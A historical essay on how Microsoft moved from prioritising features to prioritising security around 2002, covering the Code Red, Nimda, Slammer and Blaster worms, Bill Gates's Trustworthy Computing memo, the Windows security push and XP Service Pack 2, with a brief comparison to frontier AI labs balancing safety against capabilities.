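# Microsoft's Shift from Features to Security, and What AI Labs Can Learn from It

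## How did Microsoft treat security before 2002?

For most of its history before 2002, Microsoft chose new features over security when the two conflicted. In January 2002, Bill Gates, its co-founder and chairman, sent all staff a memo telling them to choose security instead. The memo announced Trustworthy Computing, a company-wide programme for security, privacy and reliability. Companies now building the most advanced AI systems face a similar choice between making those systems safer and making them more capable, and Microsoft's experience is a possible precedent for them.

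### What Microsoft sold

Around 2000, three Microsoft products mattered most for security. Windows was an operating system, the program that runs a computer and that all its other programs depend on. Office was a bundle of programs for tasks such as writing documents and keeping spreadsheets. Internet Information Services, or IIS, was a web server, the software that sends a web page when a browser requests it.

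Windows had almost no competition on personal computers. In November 1999 the judge in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft found that the company's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90 per cent every year for a decade and had recently reached at least 95 per cent (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Findings of Fact*). Its share was still well above 80 per cent when Apple's computers were included. Office was nearly as strong, with 87 per cent of the market for packaged office suites in early 2000, against 12 per cent for Corel's WordPerfect Office, according to market research cited by Webster (2000) in the *Washington Times*.

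*Netcraft posts June 2001 Web survey* (The Register, 2001) reports that only 20 per cent of websites ran on IIS, Microsoft's web server, while 63 per cent ran on Apache, a free rival. The figures came from Netcraft, a firm that polls every website it can find. When Netcraft counted computers instead of sites, it found that Windows ran about half of the machines behind the public web. The shares differed because hosting companies put thousands of sites on one machine and mostly chose Apache, while organisations that ran their own site more often chose Windows. An attacker looking for IIS machines would therefore probably have found many more than the 20 per cent suggests.

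A company unhappy with IIS could move its website to Apache, but leaving Windows meant buying new programs, retraining staff and converting files, and switching to Apple also meant buying new computers. The court found that very few customers would leave Windows even if its price rose substantially, so it seems unlikely that poor security would have driven more of them away.

### How an attacker gets in

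A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the owner did not permit. The classic example is the buffer overrun, a common mistake in C and C++, which Microsoft's programmers used for most of their code.

A web server might set aside space in memory (a buffer) for an address of 200 characters. If the programmer forgot to check the length of what comes in, an attacker can send 600 characters, and the extra 400 spill into the memory next to the buffer. That memory may hold the location of the next instruction the computer should carry out. By choosing the extra characters carefully, the attacker can change that location to point to their own instructions, hidden in the same message. The server then runs them with its own privileges, which in Windows were often very broad. Steve Lipner, who ran security assurance at Microsoft, told Stevenson in 2002 (*Interview with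 Microsoft's Steve Lipner*) that features used to run whether or not the customer needed them, some with the privileges of the system itself.

The 600-character message is an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. To make one, an attacker puts the exploit in a program that looks for other vulnerable servers, sends each of them the same message, and repeats the process from each server it infects. The Code Red worm spread through IIS servers this way in the summer of 2001.

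A patch is an update that repairs a flaw in software already in use. Microsoft announced its patches in security bulletins, which it numbered by year, so MS01-059 was the fifty-ninth bulletin of 2001. One bulletin may cover several vulnerabilities, so a better unit for counting flaws is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an entry in a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own number, regardless of who made the software.

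A vulnerability does no damage until somebody exploits it. *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002), the National Research Council's digest of a decade of advice to the US government, distinguished vulnerabilities from threats (adversaries with the motive and ability to exploit them) and from risk (the likelihood that this will happen). A company could ship many vulnerabilities and see little harm as long as few people were attacking. The internet changed that by letting any attacker reach any connected machine.

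### Why features won

The National Research Council pointed out that security has no value when there is no attack, and there was no accepted way to measure it. A buyer comparing two programs could see which had the better spell-checker, but nobody could tell which had fewer buffer overruns.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave the best-known account of what follows from this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), which argued that bad incentives explain insecure systems at least as well as bad technology does. He took one of his arguments, about used cars, from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which but the buyers do not, so buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice that they get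 only bad cars, the price drops to $1,000 and the good cars leave the market. Anderson used the example to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. It also applies fairly well to ordinary software. In a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Anderson and Moore made this wider claim, arguing that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for strengthening their code.

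Ignorance was only part of the trouble, because even government agencies preferred features after the US government had asked for security. The government published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book after its cover, and asked industry to meet them. Industry did, but agencies then declined to buy the results, the National Research Council reports, because the secure systems were slower and did less than ordinary ones. They also came to market later, and some certified systems could not connect to a network because the certificate did not cover network connections.

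Anderson's second argument is that entering a software market early matters more than getting the product right, because such markets tend to end up with one winner. Three properties of these markets favour a single winner. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, because they can exchange files and because other companies write software that works with it. The first copy is expensive to make, but further copies cost almost nothing. Once customers have invested in a product, leaving it is expensive. Anderson described the resulting "Microsoft philosophy" as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational behaviour in such markets, not a personal failing of Gates's.

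The winner also has to please outside programmers, because their applications attract customers. Windows had over 70,000 applications by the court's count, while Apple's system had about 12,000. Strict security makes those programmers' work harder, so making it compulsory would have made the platform less valuable. Windows NT, the version for businesses, could control which users had access to which files, but according to Anderson these controls were often irrelevant, because most applications ran with an administrator's full privileges or needed equally dangerous services.

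The court's findings suggest why Microsoft was still in a hurry in 2000, when it already had 95 per cent of the market. The main rival to each new Windows was the old Windows, which customers already owned and which still worked. To sell upgrades, Microsoft had to offer something visibly new, persuade outside programmers to use it, and keep old applications running. New features added code that nobody had yet attacked, and compatibility made it harder to throw out old code that programmers had written without attackers in mind. Michael Howard, one of Microsoft's leading security engineers, told Wiechers in *Michael Howard Discusses the Secure Windows Initiative* in 2003 that this legacy code was the biggest challenge for developers who wanted to write secure applications. IIS still had a strong competitor, so Microsoft was also still competing to win that market.

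Software licences, including Microsoft's, disclaimed liability for damage caused by flaws, so customers bore the loss when an attacker got in. They also bore the cost of patching, which for a careful company included testing each patch in case it broke something else. Some of the harm fell on people who had never bought the software. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that a user might happily spend $100 to protect a computer but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon.

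Anderson's evidence that liability matters comes from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent it where it worked. This comparison covers only a few countries and isn't a controlled study, but the rules differed sharply and the result is what one would expect. The National Research Council drew a similar lesson for software and in 2002 suggested that lawmakers consider making vendors more liable for breaches.

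Anderson reasoned from incentives and had no inside evidence, such as minutes of Microsoft's meetings. His argument shows that a well-run company could neglect security without making a commercial mistake, and that good intentions among its engineers would not have been enough to change this.

### The people who worked on security

Microsoft had few engineers handling reports of vulnerabilities. Steve Lipner joined in about 1999 to take over the team that did this work, which he recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* was just himself and one other person. They renamed it the Microsoft Security Response Center in 2000, and by that summer it had five or six staff to cover every product the company made.

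The Response Center dealt with flaws that outsiders had already found. A second group, the Secure Windows Initiative, was supposed to remove flaws before release. Lipner says it started in early 2000 and served the whole company despite its name. Howard, writing twenty years later, gives 2001, but Lipner's date is probably safer because it comes from a 2002 interview. The group began with two or three people, whose job was to review all the code in Windows and report security bugs for repair. Lipner later called this "a completely naive approach". Anderson gives the length of Windows 2000 as 35 million lines. Three people who each read a thousand lines every working day would have needed more than forty years to read it all.

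Even a far larger team would have been in trouble, because an attacker needs only one bug while the defender has to find them all. Anderson illustrated this with some arithmetic. Suppose Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, so there is only a 1 in 100 chance that they include the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, but his own assumptions lead to the figures used here, which strengthen his point.) Anderson did see ways to improve the defender's chances. If half of the dangerous bugs were of one type, for instance, a change to the compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program, might fix all of that type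 at once.

Howard's *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative*, which seems to date from late 2001, describes the Initiative as a central consulting team that had trained more than 3,000 members of product teams in the past year. On a "Security Review Day", a product's developers heard about typical flaws and then looked for them in their own work. In a two-hour meeting, the Initiative could help a team list 20 to 40 ways to attack its product. After each security bulletin, its staff traced how the bug had arisen and added the lesson to the training. They also added known types of error to tools that scan code automatically, helped design a compiler setting that blocks some buffer overruns, and answered more than 50 e-mails a day from colleagues who asked, for example, whether a piece of code was safe.

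Much of what Microsoft later made compulsory already existed before 2002, but product teams could ignore security advice. Howard and Lipner describe teaching, reviewing and consulting, and neither mentions a power to delay a release. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), Howard wrote that working with one team after another went well but "simply wasn't scalable".

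Christopher Budd, who joined the Response Center in April 2001, gives the plainest account of how little authority its staff had. He described it a decade later in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo*. The Center then belonged to the marketing organisation for Windows Server, the only part of the company that saw any value in fixing reported vulnerabilities. Other product groups resisted so often that Budd and his colleagues kept a list of their excuses, among them "It's just a theoretical issue". At times the staff felt closer to the outside researchers who reported the flaws than to their own colleagues. Budd credits the Gates memo with giving them the power to do the right thing, which implies that they had lacked it. He admires the memo and may have made the years before it sound worse than they were. Still, his account fits the other evidence that Microsoft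 had only a handful of security specialists and that nobody else in the company had to listen to them.

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models, face a comparable choice today. They compete on capabilities, meaning what a model can do, such as writing software or planning an experiment, much as Microsoft competed on features. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their developers did not intend.

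## What made Microsoft change course in 2001 and 2002?

The worms Code Red and Nimda did the most to change Microsoft's course. They attacked its software in the summer and autumn of 2001, when the company was about to launch a new generation of internet products that depended on customers' trust. In December, senior managers approved a plan to stop work on Windows and look for security flaws. Accounts of the change usually start a month later, with the memo Gates sent in January 2002.

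| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2001 | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw that Code Red will use |
| 19 July 2001 | Code Red infects about 359,000 computers |
| August 2001 | The Federal Trade Commission contacts Microsoft about its Passport service |
| 18 September 2001 | Nimda begins to spread |
| Late September 2001 | Gartner advises some companies to look for alternatives to IIS |
| 3 October 2001 | Microsoft announces a programme to help customers secure their systems |
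| October to December 2001 | The .NET team stops other work to look for security flaws |
| December 2001 | Senior managers approve a similar plan for Windows |
| 15 January 2002 | Gates sends his memo |
| 10 March 2002 | *USA Today* publishes the Air Force's warning to Microsoft |
| 8 August 2002 | Microsoft settles with the Federal Trade Commission |

### Code Red

The flaw behind Code Red was a buffer overrun in a search component that came with IIS. Microsoft (2001) announced it on 18 June in bulletin MS01-033, together with a patch. The overrun happened before the component checked who was giving it administrative commands, so anyone who could connect to the server could exploit it. The attacker's code then ran with the privileges of the operating system.

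Customers were at risk even if they never used the search function. Windows 2000 Server automatically installed IIS, which in turn installed the component. Administrators could disconnect the component by changing a setting, but Windows changed it back whenever they added or removed other parts of the system.

The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and did little damage because of a mistake in how it chose targets. It picked addresses with a random number generator, but every copy started the generator from the same value, called a seed, so every infected machine attacked the same addresses in the same order. On 19 July a version with varying seeds began to spread. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours. They watched blocks of internet addresses for computers that tried at least twice to contact machines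 that did not exist, as a computer picking addresses at random would. CERT/CC (2001), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of attacks, put the number infected in the first wave at 280,000 or more.

A growth curve that roughly fits the data implies that the number of infected machines doubled about every 26 minutes in the early hours. Administrators had almost no time to react, and the worm infected many machines while their owners were still installing the patch.

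The patch was 31 days old by then. Moore and colleagues date it to 26 June, but a customer quoted in *IIS Security Tip* (2001) had already installed it on 18 June. In late July, Moore and colleagues began checking 10,000 of the infected machines each day for the patch. Despite heavy news coverage and a forecast that the worm would return on 1 August, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5 per cent a day. The patched share rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm returned.

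Many owners probably didn't know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, although public web servers normally run all night. Moore and colleagues suspected that these were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. They found that the groups of addresses with the most infected machines, as many as 200 at a time, belonged to Microsoft.

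Until then Microsoft had mostly fixed flaws after outsiders reported them and left customers to install the patches. This approach failed with Code Red even though Microsoft had released the patch in good time. The company had not kept its own machines patched, so it could hardly expect small businesses to do better.

### Nimda

The Nimda worm began to spread on 18 September, a week after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. CERT/CC (2001) described several ways it spread. It copied itself into shared folders and mailed itself as an attachment, which computers with older versions of Microsoft's browser ran as soon as somebody previewed the message. It also broke into IIS servers through known flaws, or through back doors (hidden ways in) that another worm, Code Red II, had left in August. It then altered the web pages on each server so that they could infect visitors' computers.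 CERT/CC advised victims to erase their disks and reinstall everything.

Microsoft had also already released patches for these flaws. *Nimda Worm Alert* (Roculan, 2001) listed five relevant Microsoft bulletins, two of them from 2000. One of those two was about a year old. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Points to Old Patch for Code Blue Protection* (2001) had pointed this out five days earlier, when a smaller worm was using the same flaw. InternetNews' *FBI, CERT Warn New Worm Spreading Fast* dated the bulletin on the e-mail flaw to 29 March 2001.

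Most estimates of the damage came from security companies, which had some incentive to give high figures. eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths* (2001) reports that Trend Micro put the number of infected machines at about 180,000 within days, while Network Associates thought it could reach 2 million and that the clean-up could cost more than $500 million.

People in the industry disagreed about who was to blame. One security manager told eWeek that administrators who ignored patches were at fault, since a software vendor would not run their servers for them. Roman Danyliw of CERT/CC also wanted faster patching, but he thought the real solution was for software companies to remove the holes before release. Microsoft initially leaned towards the security manager's view. Its spokesman Jim Desler said companies with all the recommended patches had escaped harm from Nimda.

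### Would customers leave?

The best-known criticism came from Gartner, a technology consulting firm that seldom tells companies to avoid a particular product. Its analyst John Pescatore recommended that companies hit by both worms "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS" (quoted by Bekker, in *Gartner*). He conceded that rival web servers also had flaws, but said that patches for IIS arrived "almost weekly" and that installing them made IIS expensive to own. He expected attacks to continue until Microsoft had completely rewritten IIS, which he thought would not happen before the end of 2002.

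At least one insurer, J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers, was already charging customers who used IIS up to 15 per cent more, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, and had decided to do so before Code Red. Its surveys of more than 400 companies suggested that administrators of Windows systems had less training and changed jobs more often than those who ran open-source systems, so patches could go uninstalled. It gave a discount to customers who could prove they kept their systems patched. Other insurers did not follow. Chubb, a much larger one, said it would still cover a company hit by both worms if the company could show it took security seriously.

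Few customers switched. Bekker (2001), in *Netcraft No Flight from IIS Yet*, reported that about 80,000 addresses stopped running IIS in September, but only around 2,000 of them were running a rival server. Most owners seemed to have taken their sites down or blocked outside access. In October competitors began offering special deals to IIS users, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Netcraft on IIS Whole Lotta Rippin n Replacin Goin On* (2001). The next survey by Netcraft (2001) showed that Microsoft's share of active websites fell from 28.5 to 26.4 per cent, though its share of all websites, including inactive ones, rose over the same month. Baseline puts Microsoft's share at 30.75 per cent at the end of the year and concludes that users had ignored Gartner's advice. Cherry (2001), in *Abandon IIS?*, gives two reasons why they might have done so: switching could be expensive, and a new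 platform did not guarantee better security.

Lost sales therefore can't explain much of Microsoft's response, but the fear of losing them might. Cherry (2001), in *Get Secure, Stay Secure*, reports that in the two weeks after Nimda, the Windows division reviewed its security programmes and held conference calls with important customers around the world. On 3 October the company announced the Strategic Technology Protection Program, which offered customers free support and tools for securing their systems. Brian Valentine, who ran the Windows division, said in a statement published by Microsoft (2001) that the company had "a special obligation" to help protect the internet and its customers' data. Cherry saw this as a sharp change, because Microsoft had previously seemed to think that it was just a bigger target than its competitors and had no greater obligation to customers than they did.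 Desler, quoted by Bekker (2001) in *Microsoft Launches Security Initiative*, said that two high-profile attacks had made a response necessary.

The programme mostly helped customers cope with software that Microsoft had already sold. Lipner told Stevenson that it was a short-term response, and that his colleagues then began to ask, "What can we do to get ahead of this". He said that Trustworthy Computing grew largely out of that question. His account is the most direct evidence that the worms caused the change, and he gave it in an interview only a year after them.

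### Pressure from the government

John Gilligan, then deputy chief information officer of the US Air Force, was among the first large buyers to demand better software. Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* reports that he said in October 2001 that nobody could afford to keep racing hackers to "find and patch" flaws. He wanted government agencies to insist on safer products and pay more for them if necessary. This was notable because agencies had earlier refused to buy secure systems the government itself had requested.

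Gilligan aimed his October speech at the whole software industry. He became the Air Force's chief information officer in November, with a technology budget of $6 billion a year, and told senior Microsoft executives that he expected more secure software. *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002) made the warning public on 10 March, reporting that the Air Force would give its business to whichever suppliers offered better security. Lipner's answer was "Message received". Acohido presents the Gates memo as a reaction to criticism from the Air Force and others. The public warning came too late to affect the December plan, and the private one may have too, since Acohido does not say when Gilligan met the executives.

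It could still help keep the company on course. Gilligan later told SC Media that the Air Force had been spending more on patching than on the software itself. In the summer of 2003, the Air Force began talks with Microsoft about combining its contracts, and Gilligan made security the priority. The resulting deal, worth roughly $500 million, required all 525,000 Air Force personnel to use standard secure settings or lose access to the network.

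Regulators had taken an interest in Microsoft before the memo, but over a much narrower matter, its Passport service. Passport let people sign in to many websites with one password, and a related service stored their credit card numbers. In July 2001 a coalition of consumer groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from deceptive business practices. In an interview published by Microsoft (2002), Brad Smith, the company's general counsel, said the FTC approached Microsoft in August.

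The FTC announced the settlement a year later (FTC, 2002). The commission had charged Microsoft with making false claims about Passport's security and privacy, but did not need to show that anyone had broken in. Microsoft agreed to run a comprehensive security programme for Passport and similar services and to have an independent professional certify it every two years. The order would last 20 years, and each violation could cost $11,000. Smith said that security measures that had seemed reasonable in 1999 no longer did.

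The inquiry may have worried Microsoft's lawyers in late 2001, but Lipner and Howard do not mention it in their accounts of the change. It also did not cover Windows or IIS. The charges concerned Microsoft's promises about an online service, whereas its licences promised very little about the software on customers' own machines. The settlement came seven months after the memo, so the audits could only hold the company to a course it had already chosen.

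The National Research Council did not publish its proposal to make software vendors more liable until January 2002, too late to affect the December plan. The proposal was only one option for lawmakers to consider, and the council credits the idea to its own 1991 report. Microsoft had therefore faced the possibility of such a law for a decade without changing course.

### Why Microsoft needed trust

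The size of the damage cannot fully explain the timing either. Acohido gives estimates of $8 billion for the Love Bug, an e-mail virus that spread through Microsoft's software in 2000, and $5 billion for the 2001 attacks, Code Red and Nimda, together. These estimates are very rough, but they don't suggest that the 2001 attacks did more damage. By late 2001, however, Microsoft was close to releasing .NET, its plan to move from separate programs on each computer to services that exchange data over the internet. A company that already doubted whether Microsoft could protect its web server had little reason to build its business on such services.

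The Common Language Runtime, the central part of .NET, was software that ran other programs and checked how they used memory. Programmers who wrote for it could not create buffer overruns in the usual way, but a flaw in the runtime itself could put every program that relied on it at risk. In October 2001 the .NET security team asked Howard to look at flaws it had found. He recalled in Microsoft's anniversary collection that the flaws were serious enough for the team to pause development, train everybody and look for more. Lipner places the main work in November and December and says that between one and two thousand people took part. They worked only on security until they were comfortable releasing the product.

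This gave Lipner's group a model for Windows, where the work would involve almost 9,000 people and much older code. In 2002, Lipner told Stevenson that they drew up a plan and a schedule in December and got approval "up through pretty senior levels". He later told Infosecurity Magazine that he took the idea to his boss and then to a vice president, and "nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no". The 2002 account is probably more reliable on dates, but the later one suggests that the approval may have been less definite than he first implied, and that his group continued because nobody stopped it.

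Gates was meanwhile hearing about security from both Craig Mundie and Howard. Mundie, who reported to Gates, had spent months working out a company-wide programme. In December Howard explained vulnerabilities to Gates in a two-hour meeting and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had just published with his colleague David LeBlanc. Gates e-mailed the following Monday to say that he had read the book and loved it. A few days later Mundie told Howard about the plan that became Trustworthy Computing. Mundie had started his work before the meeting, so Howard probably strengthened Gates's interest more than he created it.

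### The memo

Gates sent the memo to all full-time staff on 15 January 2002, and The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. He wrote that making .NET trustworthy was now more important than any other part of the company's work, because otherwise people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest. People in rich countries used electricity, water and telephones without worrying whether they would work, he wrote, but computing fell well short of that, and some companies were slow to do business online as a result. He cited the September 11 attacks and the computer viruses of 2001 as reminders that important systems had to be secure.

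He also argued that because Microsoft's products increasingly worked together, a flaw in one could damage customers' opinion of the whole company. Microsoft had attracted customers by adding features, but he said "all those great features won't matter unless customers trust our software", so he told staff to choose security over features.

Gates made a commercial case for security. Anderson had explained why a company fighting for a new market would ship early and repair its product later. In the memo, Gates claimed, in effect, that this no longer worked, because customers would not enter the next market until Microsoft had earned their trust. He also used the memo to promote .NET, which he described as designed for security "from the ground up". The Register suspected a "PR smokescreen". Gates had praised the changes that protected Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail program, from viruses, and The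 Register replied that this simple fix had come after years of public humiliation.

The memo contained no budget or deadline, and Gates did not say who would decide when a product team and a security engineer disagreed. He did list work already under way, including the December review of .NET's programming tools, and said the Windows division would do similar reviews in the coming months. This supports Lipner's claim that the Windows plan came before the memo. The timetable also supports it, because Lipner's colleagues began training 8,500 people in the last week of January, and it would have been very hard to organise that from nothing in two weeks.

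The memo and the Windows plan were connected, however. Lipner's group worked closely with Mundie's, so the managers who approved the plan in December may well have known that Gates was about to make security a priority. Nearly all the evidence about these weeks comes from Microsoft employees who were proud of the result, and none of them describes what those managers said to each other.

The memo probably mattered most outside Windows. Between March and the summer of 2002, the teams that made Office, the Exchange e-mail server and the SQL Server database also each stopped development for one to two months to work on security. Lipner said the security work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened without the Trustworthy Computing Initiative".

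## What did the halt in Windows development involve, and what did it cost?

From 1 February 2002, about 8,500 people who worked on Windows stopped their other work and spent two months only finding and fixing security flaws, which is known as a security push. The push cost more than $100 million and did little for the software that customers were already using, which worms attacked in January and August 2003. Microsoft then moved engineers from the next version of Windows to repair the current one, which was probably a bigger sacrifice than the push.

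### Two months without new features

In January, Lipner's group wrote the training material and a list of checks for each piece of code. It also built a database so that an individual developer would sign off each file in Windows. Lipner told Stevenson that about four people, including Howard, did all the training in the last week of the month. They filled a room for 950 people ten times, with separate courses for developers, testers and program managers (who specify what a feature should do). According to Microsoft (2003), the company also trained the people who wrote the manuals.

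The teams started with threat models, which are structured lists of what an attacker could go after, how, and what would prevent it. For a web server, one entry might be the messages it accepts from strangers, the danger that a long one overruns a buffer, and the length check that should stop this. The teams used the models to decide what to examine first, based on how exposed each part was and how much harm a failure could do. They gave top priority to the sample code that came with Windows. None of it ran as part of the system, but outside programmers copied it into their own applications, along with any flaws. Microsoft reports that the teams found half of the bugs in the push through threat modelling, so reading the code line by line would probably have missed many of them.

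*Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) describes how program managers then reviewed the specifications of their features, developers reviewed their code, and testers reviewed their test plans and attacked the product. In design reviews, the teams looked for ways to reduce the attack surface (the parts of a program that an outsider can reach) and to make an attacker overcome two defences instead of one. For example, when a program loaded a shared file of code, Windows used to search the folder where the user was working before it searched its own folder. An attacker could plant a file with the right name in the user's folder and get the program to run it, so Microsoft reversed the search order.

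Thousands of people could read all of Windows, which two or three reviewers could never have done. The new server version had about 50 million lines. If only a third of the 8,500 people were programmers and each read a thousand lines a day, they could have covered it in under four weeks. Most of them were new to the work, however. Lipner later told Infosecurity Magazine that people don't talk about how chaotic the push was. He said his staff were "one step ahead of the developers at every turn", and he called their threat modelling methods "immature and pretty awful". He thought one of their biggest mistakes was trying to turn every developer into a penetration tester, someone who attacks a system to find its flaws, because most would not be good at it.

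The security staff learned from the product teams as well. In the BlueHat Podcast episode *Michael Howard on Secure by Design vs Secure by Default* (2024), Howard recalled that the team that adapted Windows to other languages wrote a paper on the security problems specific to that work. The paper became a chapter in the second edition of *Writing Secure Code*.

By the end of March the teams had changed some designs and knew what else they had to do. They made most of the repairs after returning to normal development. Lipner had already concluded that threat modelling came too late in this project and should start earlier in the next one.

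Microsoft followed the same basic plan in its security pushes for SQL Server, Exchange, Office, its programming tools and its software for online shops. The SQL Server team finished its threat models before working on the code. The Windows teams had needed to do both at once because customers were already using a test version of the new server system.

### Money, time and lost functions

Microsoft had planned to stop for one month, but in July 2002 Gates told customers that the halt had taken nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million (Abreu, 2002, *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*). *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reported that most of that came from the pause in writing code. The total comes to about $12,000 per engineer for two months, or $70,000 a year, so it probably covers little besides wages and is unlikely to include sales lost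 through delay.

Accounts of the scale of the halt differ. A year later Microsoft said that it had involved 11,000 engineers and lasted ten weeks, and Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, put it at ten to twelve weeks. Two months is probably closer, since both Gates and Howard and Lipner (2003), in *Inside the Windows security push*, give that figure. The longer estimates may include the training and some of the repairs. In April 2003 Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke of a $200 million investment in Trustworthy Computing, according to MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003).

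The push also delayed Windows Server 2003, a new server system that was already late. Microsoft had planned to release it at the end of 2001, then in early 2002. BetaNews' *Longhorn Pushed to 2004, .NET Server to Debut 2003* (2002) reports a further delay to early 2003, which Microsoft blamed partly on the security review. The system went on sale on 24 April 2003, about sixteen months after the original date, and a two-month halt can explain only part of that. According to Thurrott, Microsoft also stopped work on service packs (large free collections of repairs) for Windows XP and Windows 2000, so existing customers had to wait longer for some repairs.

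Customers lost some functions too. Microsoft removed Universal Plug and Play, which helps a computer find other devices on a network, from the server system. It switched off more than 20 services or cut their privileges. Windows no longer installed IIS automatically, as it had on the machines that Code Red infected. Administrators who chose to install it got a version that could only serve fixed pages until they turned on more functions. Microsoft called this approach "secure by default", which means shipping software with risky or rarely used functions switched off and with the fewest privileges.

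Microsoft's developers wanted to remove some old features, but customers still depended on them, so the company left them in and turned them off. It stopped people from logging in over a network with a blank password, but did not ban blank passwords, because some customers wanted them. Thurrott thought it should have banned them anyway. Turning a function off was a fairly small concession, because a customer who needed it could turn it back on.

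### Slammer and Blaster

The push mainly improved software that Microsoft had not yet released. Some of the changes reached Windows XP in a service pack later in 2002, but most computers still ran older code. MCP Magazine expected it to take several years for even half of the Windows servers in use to run a system that Microsoft had built under the new policy, and longer for personal computers.

Russ Cooper, who edited a mailing list on Windows security, called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" in Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*. But he doubted that customers' computers had become any safer, and cited a worm that had attacked badly configured SQL Server machines.

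On 25 January 2003 a much faster worm, Slammer, attacked SQL Server through a buffer overrun. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. An outside researcher, David Litchfield, found the flaw in July 2002, despite the SQL Server team's own push.

The number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Code Red infections had doubled about every half hour. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), by the same researchers, explains the difference. A machine with Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, which often never came. Slammer fitted into a single packet, the unit in which data crosses the internet, and SQL Server accepted that packet without any prior exchange. An infected machine could therefore send copies as fast as its connection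 allowed, averaging about 4,000 a second early on.

Slammer reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Its traffic overloaded networks, although it had no instructions to destroy anything. Some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, as did the data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled flights. Many sites began to block the traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. A quick administrator might still have installed the patch during the Code Red outbreak, but Slammer spread too fast for anyone to react in time.

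Blaster followed on 11 August 2003, exploiting a buffer overrun in the part of Windows that handles requests from programs on other computers. That part ran on nearly every machine with Windows 2000 or XP, including home computers, so a victim did not need to run a server or open an e-mail. An infected computer searched for others, sent them the exploit and made each one fetch a copy of the worm. Microsoft had released the patch 26 days before the worm appeared. The flaw was also in Windows Server 2003, so the security push had missed it.

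Both worms succeeded because customers had not installed a patch that was already available. One reason they hadn't was that patches came so often. Abreu reports that Microsoft was releasing them every week and sometimes every day in 2002. Administrators had good reason to test each one before installing it. The day after Windows Server 2003 went on sale, Microsoft admitted that one of its recent critical patches caused problems on Windows XP machines.

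In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most patches together on the second Tuesday of each month, which became known as Patch Tuesday. The company said it wanted to make updates more predictable and transparent for customers. Administrators could now set aside time for testing, but a finished patch might wait for weeks while the flaw remained open. The schedule also did not help home users who never installed patches, and who needed a version of Windows that could resist attacks even when unpatched.

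### Windows XP Service Pack 2

Windows XP already had a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted connections from outside, but it was off by default. Todd Wanke, who ran the Service Pack 2 project, told Thurrott in *Programming Windows* that the first plan was simply to turn it on and release the result. He expected this to take three months.

He also recalled that Blaster and Slammer had "just hit" when a colleague first approached him. But he dates his conversation with Brian Valentine, the head of the Windows division, to June or July 2003, before Blaster appeared. Slammer and other newly discovered flaws therefore probably prompted the project, and Blaster made it more urgent.

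The plan grew after the team tested the firewall with existing applications. Wanke describes a series of meetings with 30 to 40 people, half of them executives, about which problems they could solve and how soon. According to Microsoft's *WinXP SP2* (2005), an invitation to propose security features drew a "standing room only" crowd the next day. Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, decided to make all the disruptive changes together: "If we're going to break everything, let's break everything once". He accepted that some old applications would stop working, which was a departure for Microsoft.

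The finished service pack had protections for the network, memory, e-mail and web browsing. One used new processors from AMD and Intel to stop a computer from running instructions in memory meant for data, where attackers who exploit a buffer overrun often put their code. Microsoft released the pack on 6 August 2004 (Cherry, 2004, *Microsoft Slowly Delivering on Security Promises*). It was free, although Thurrott, in another part of *Programming Windows*, judges it big enough to have sold as a new version of Windows.

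### The cost to the next Windows

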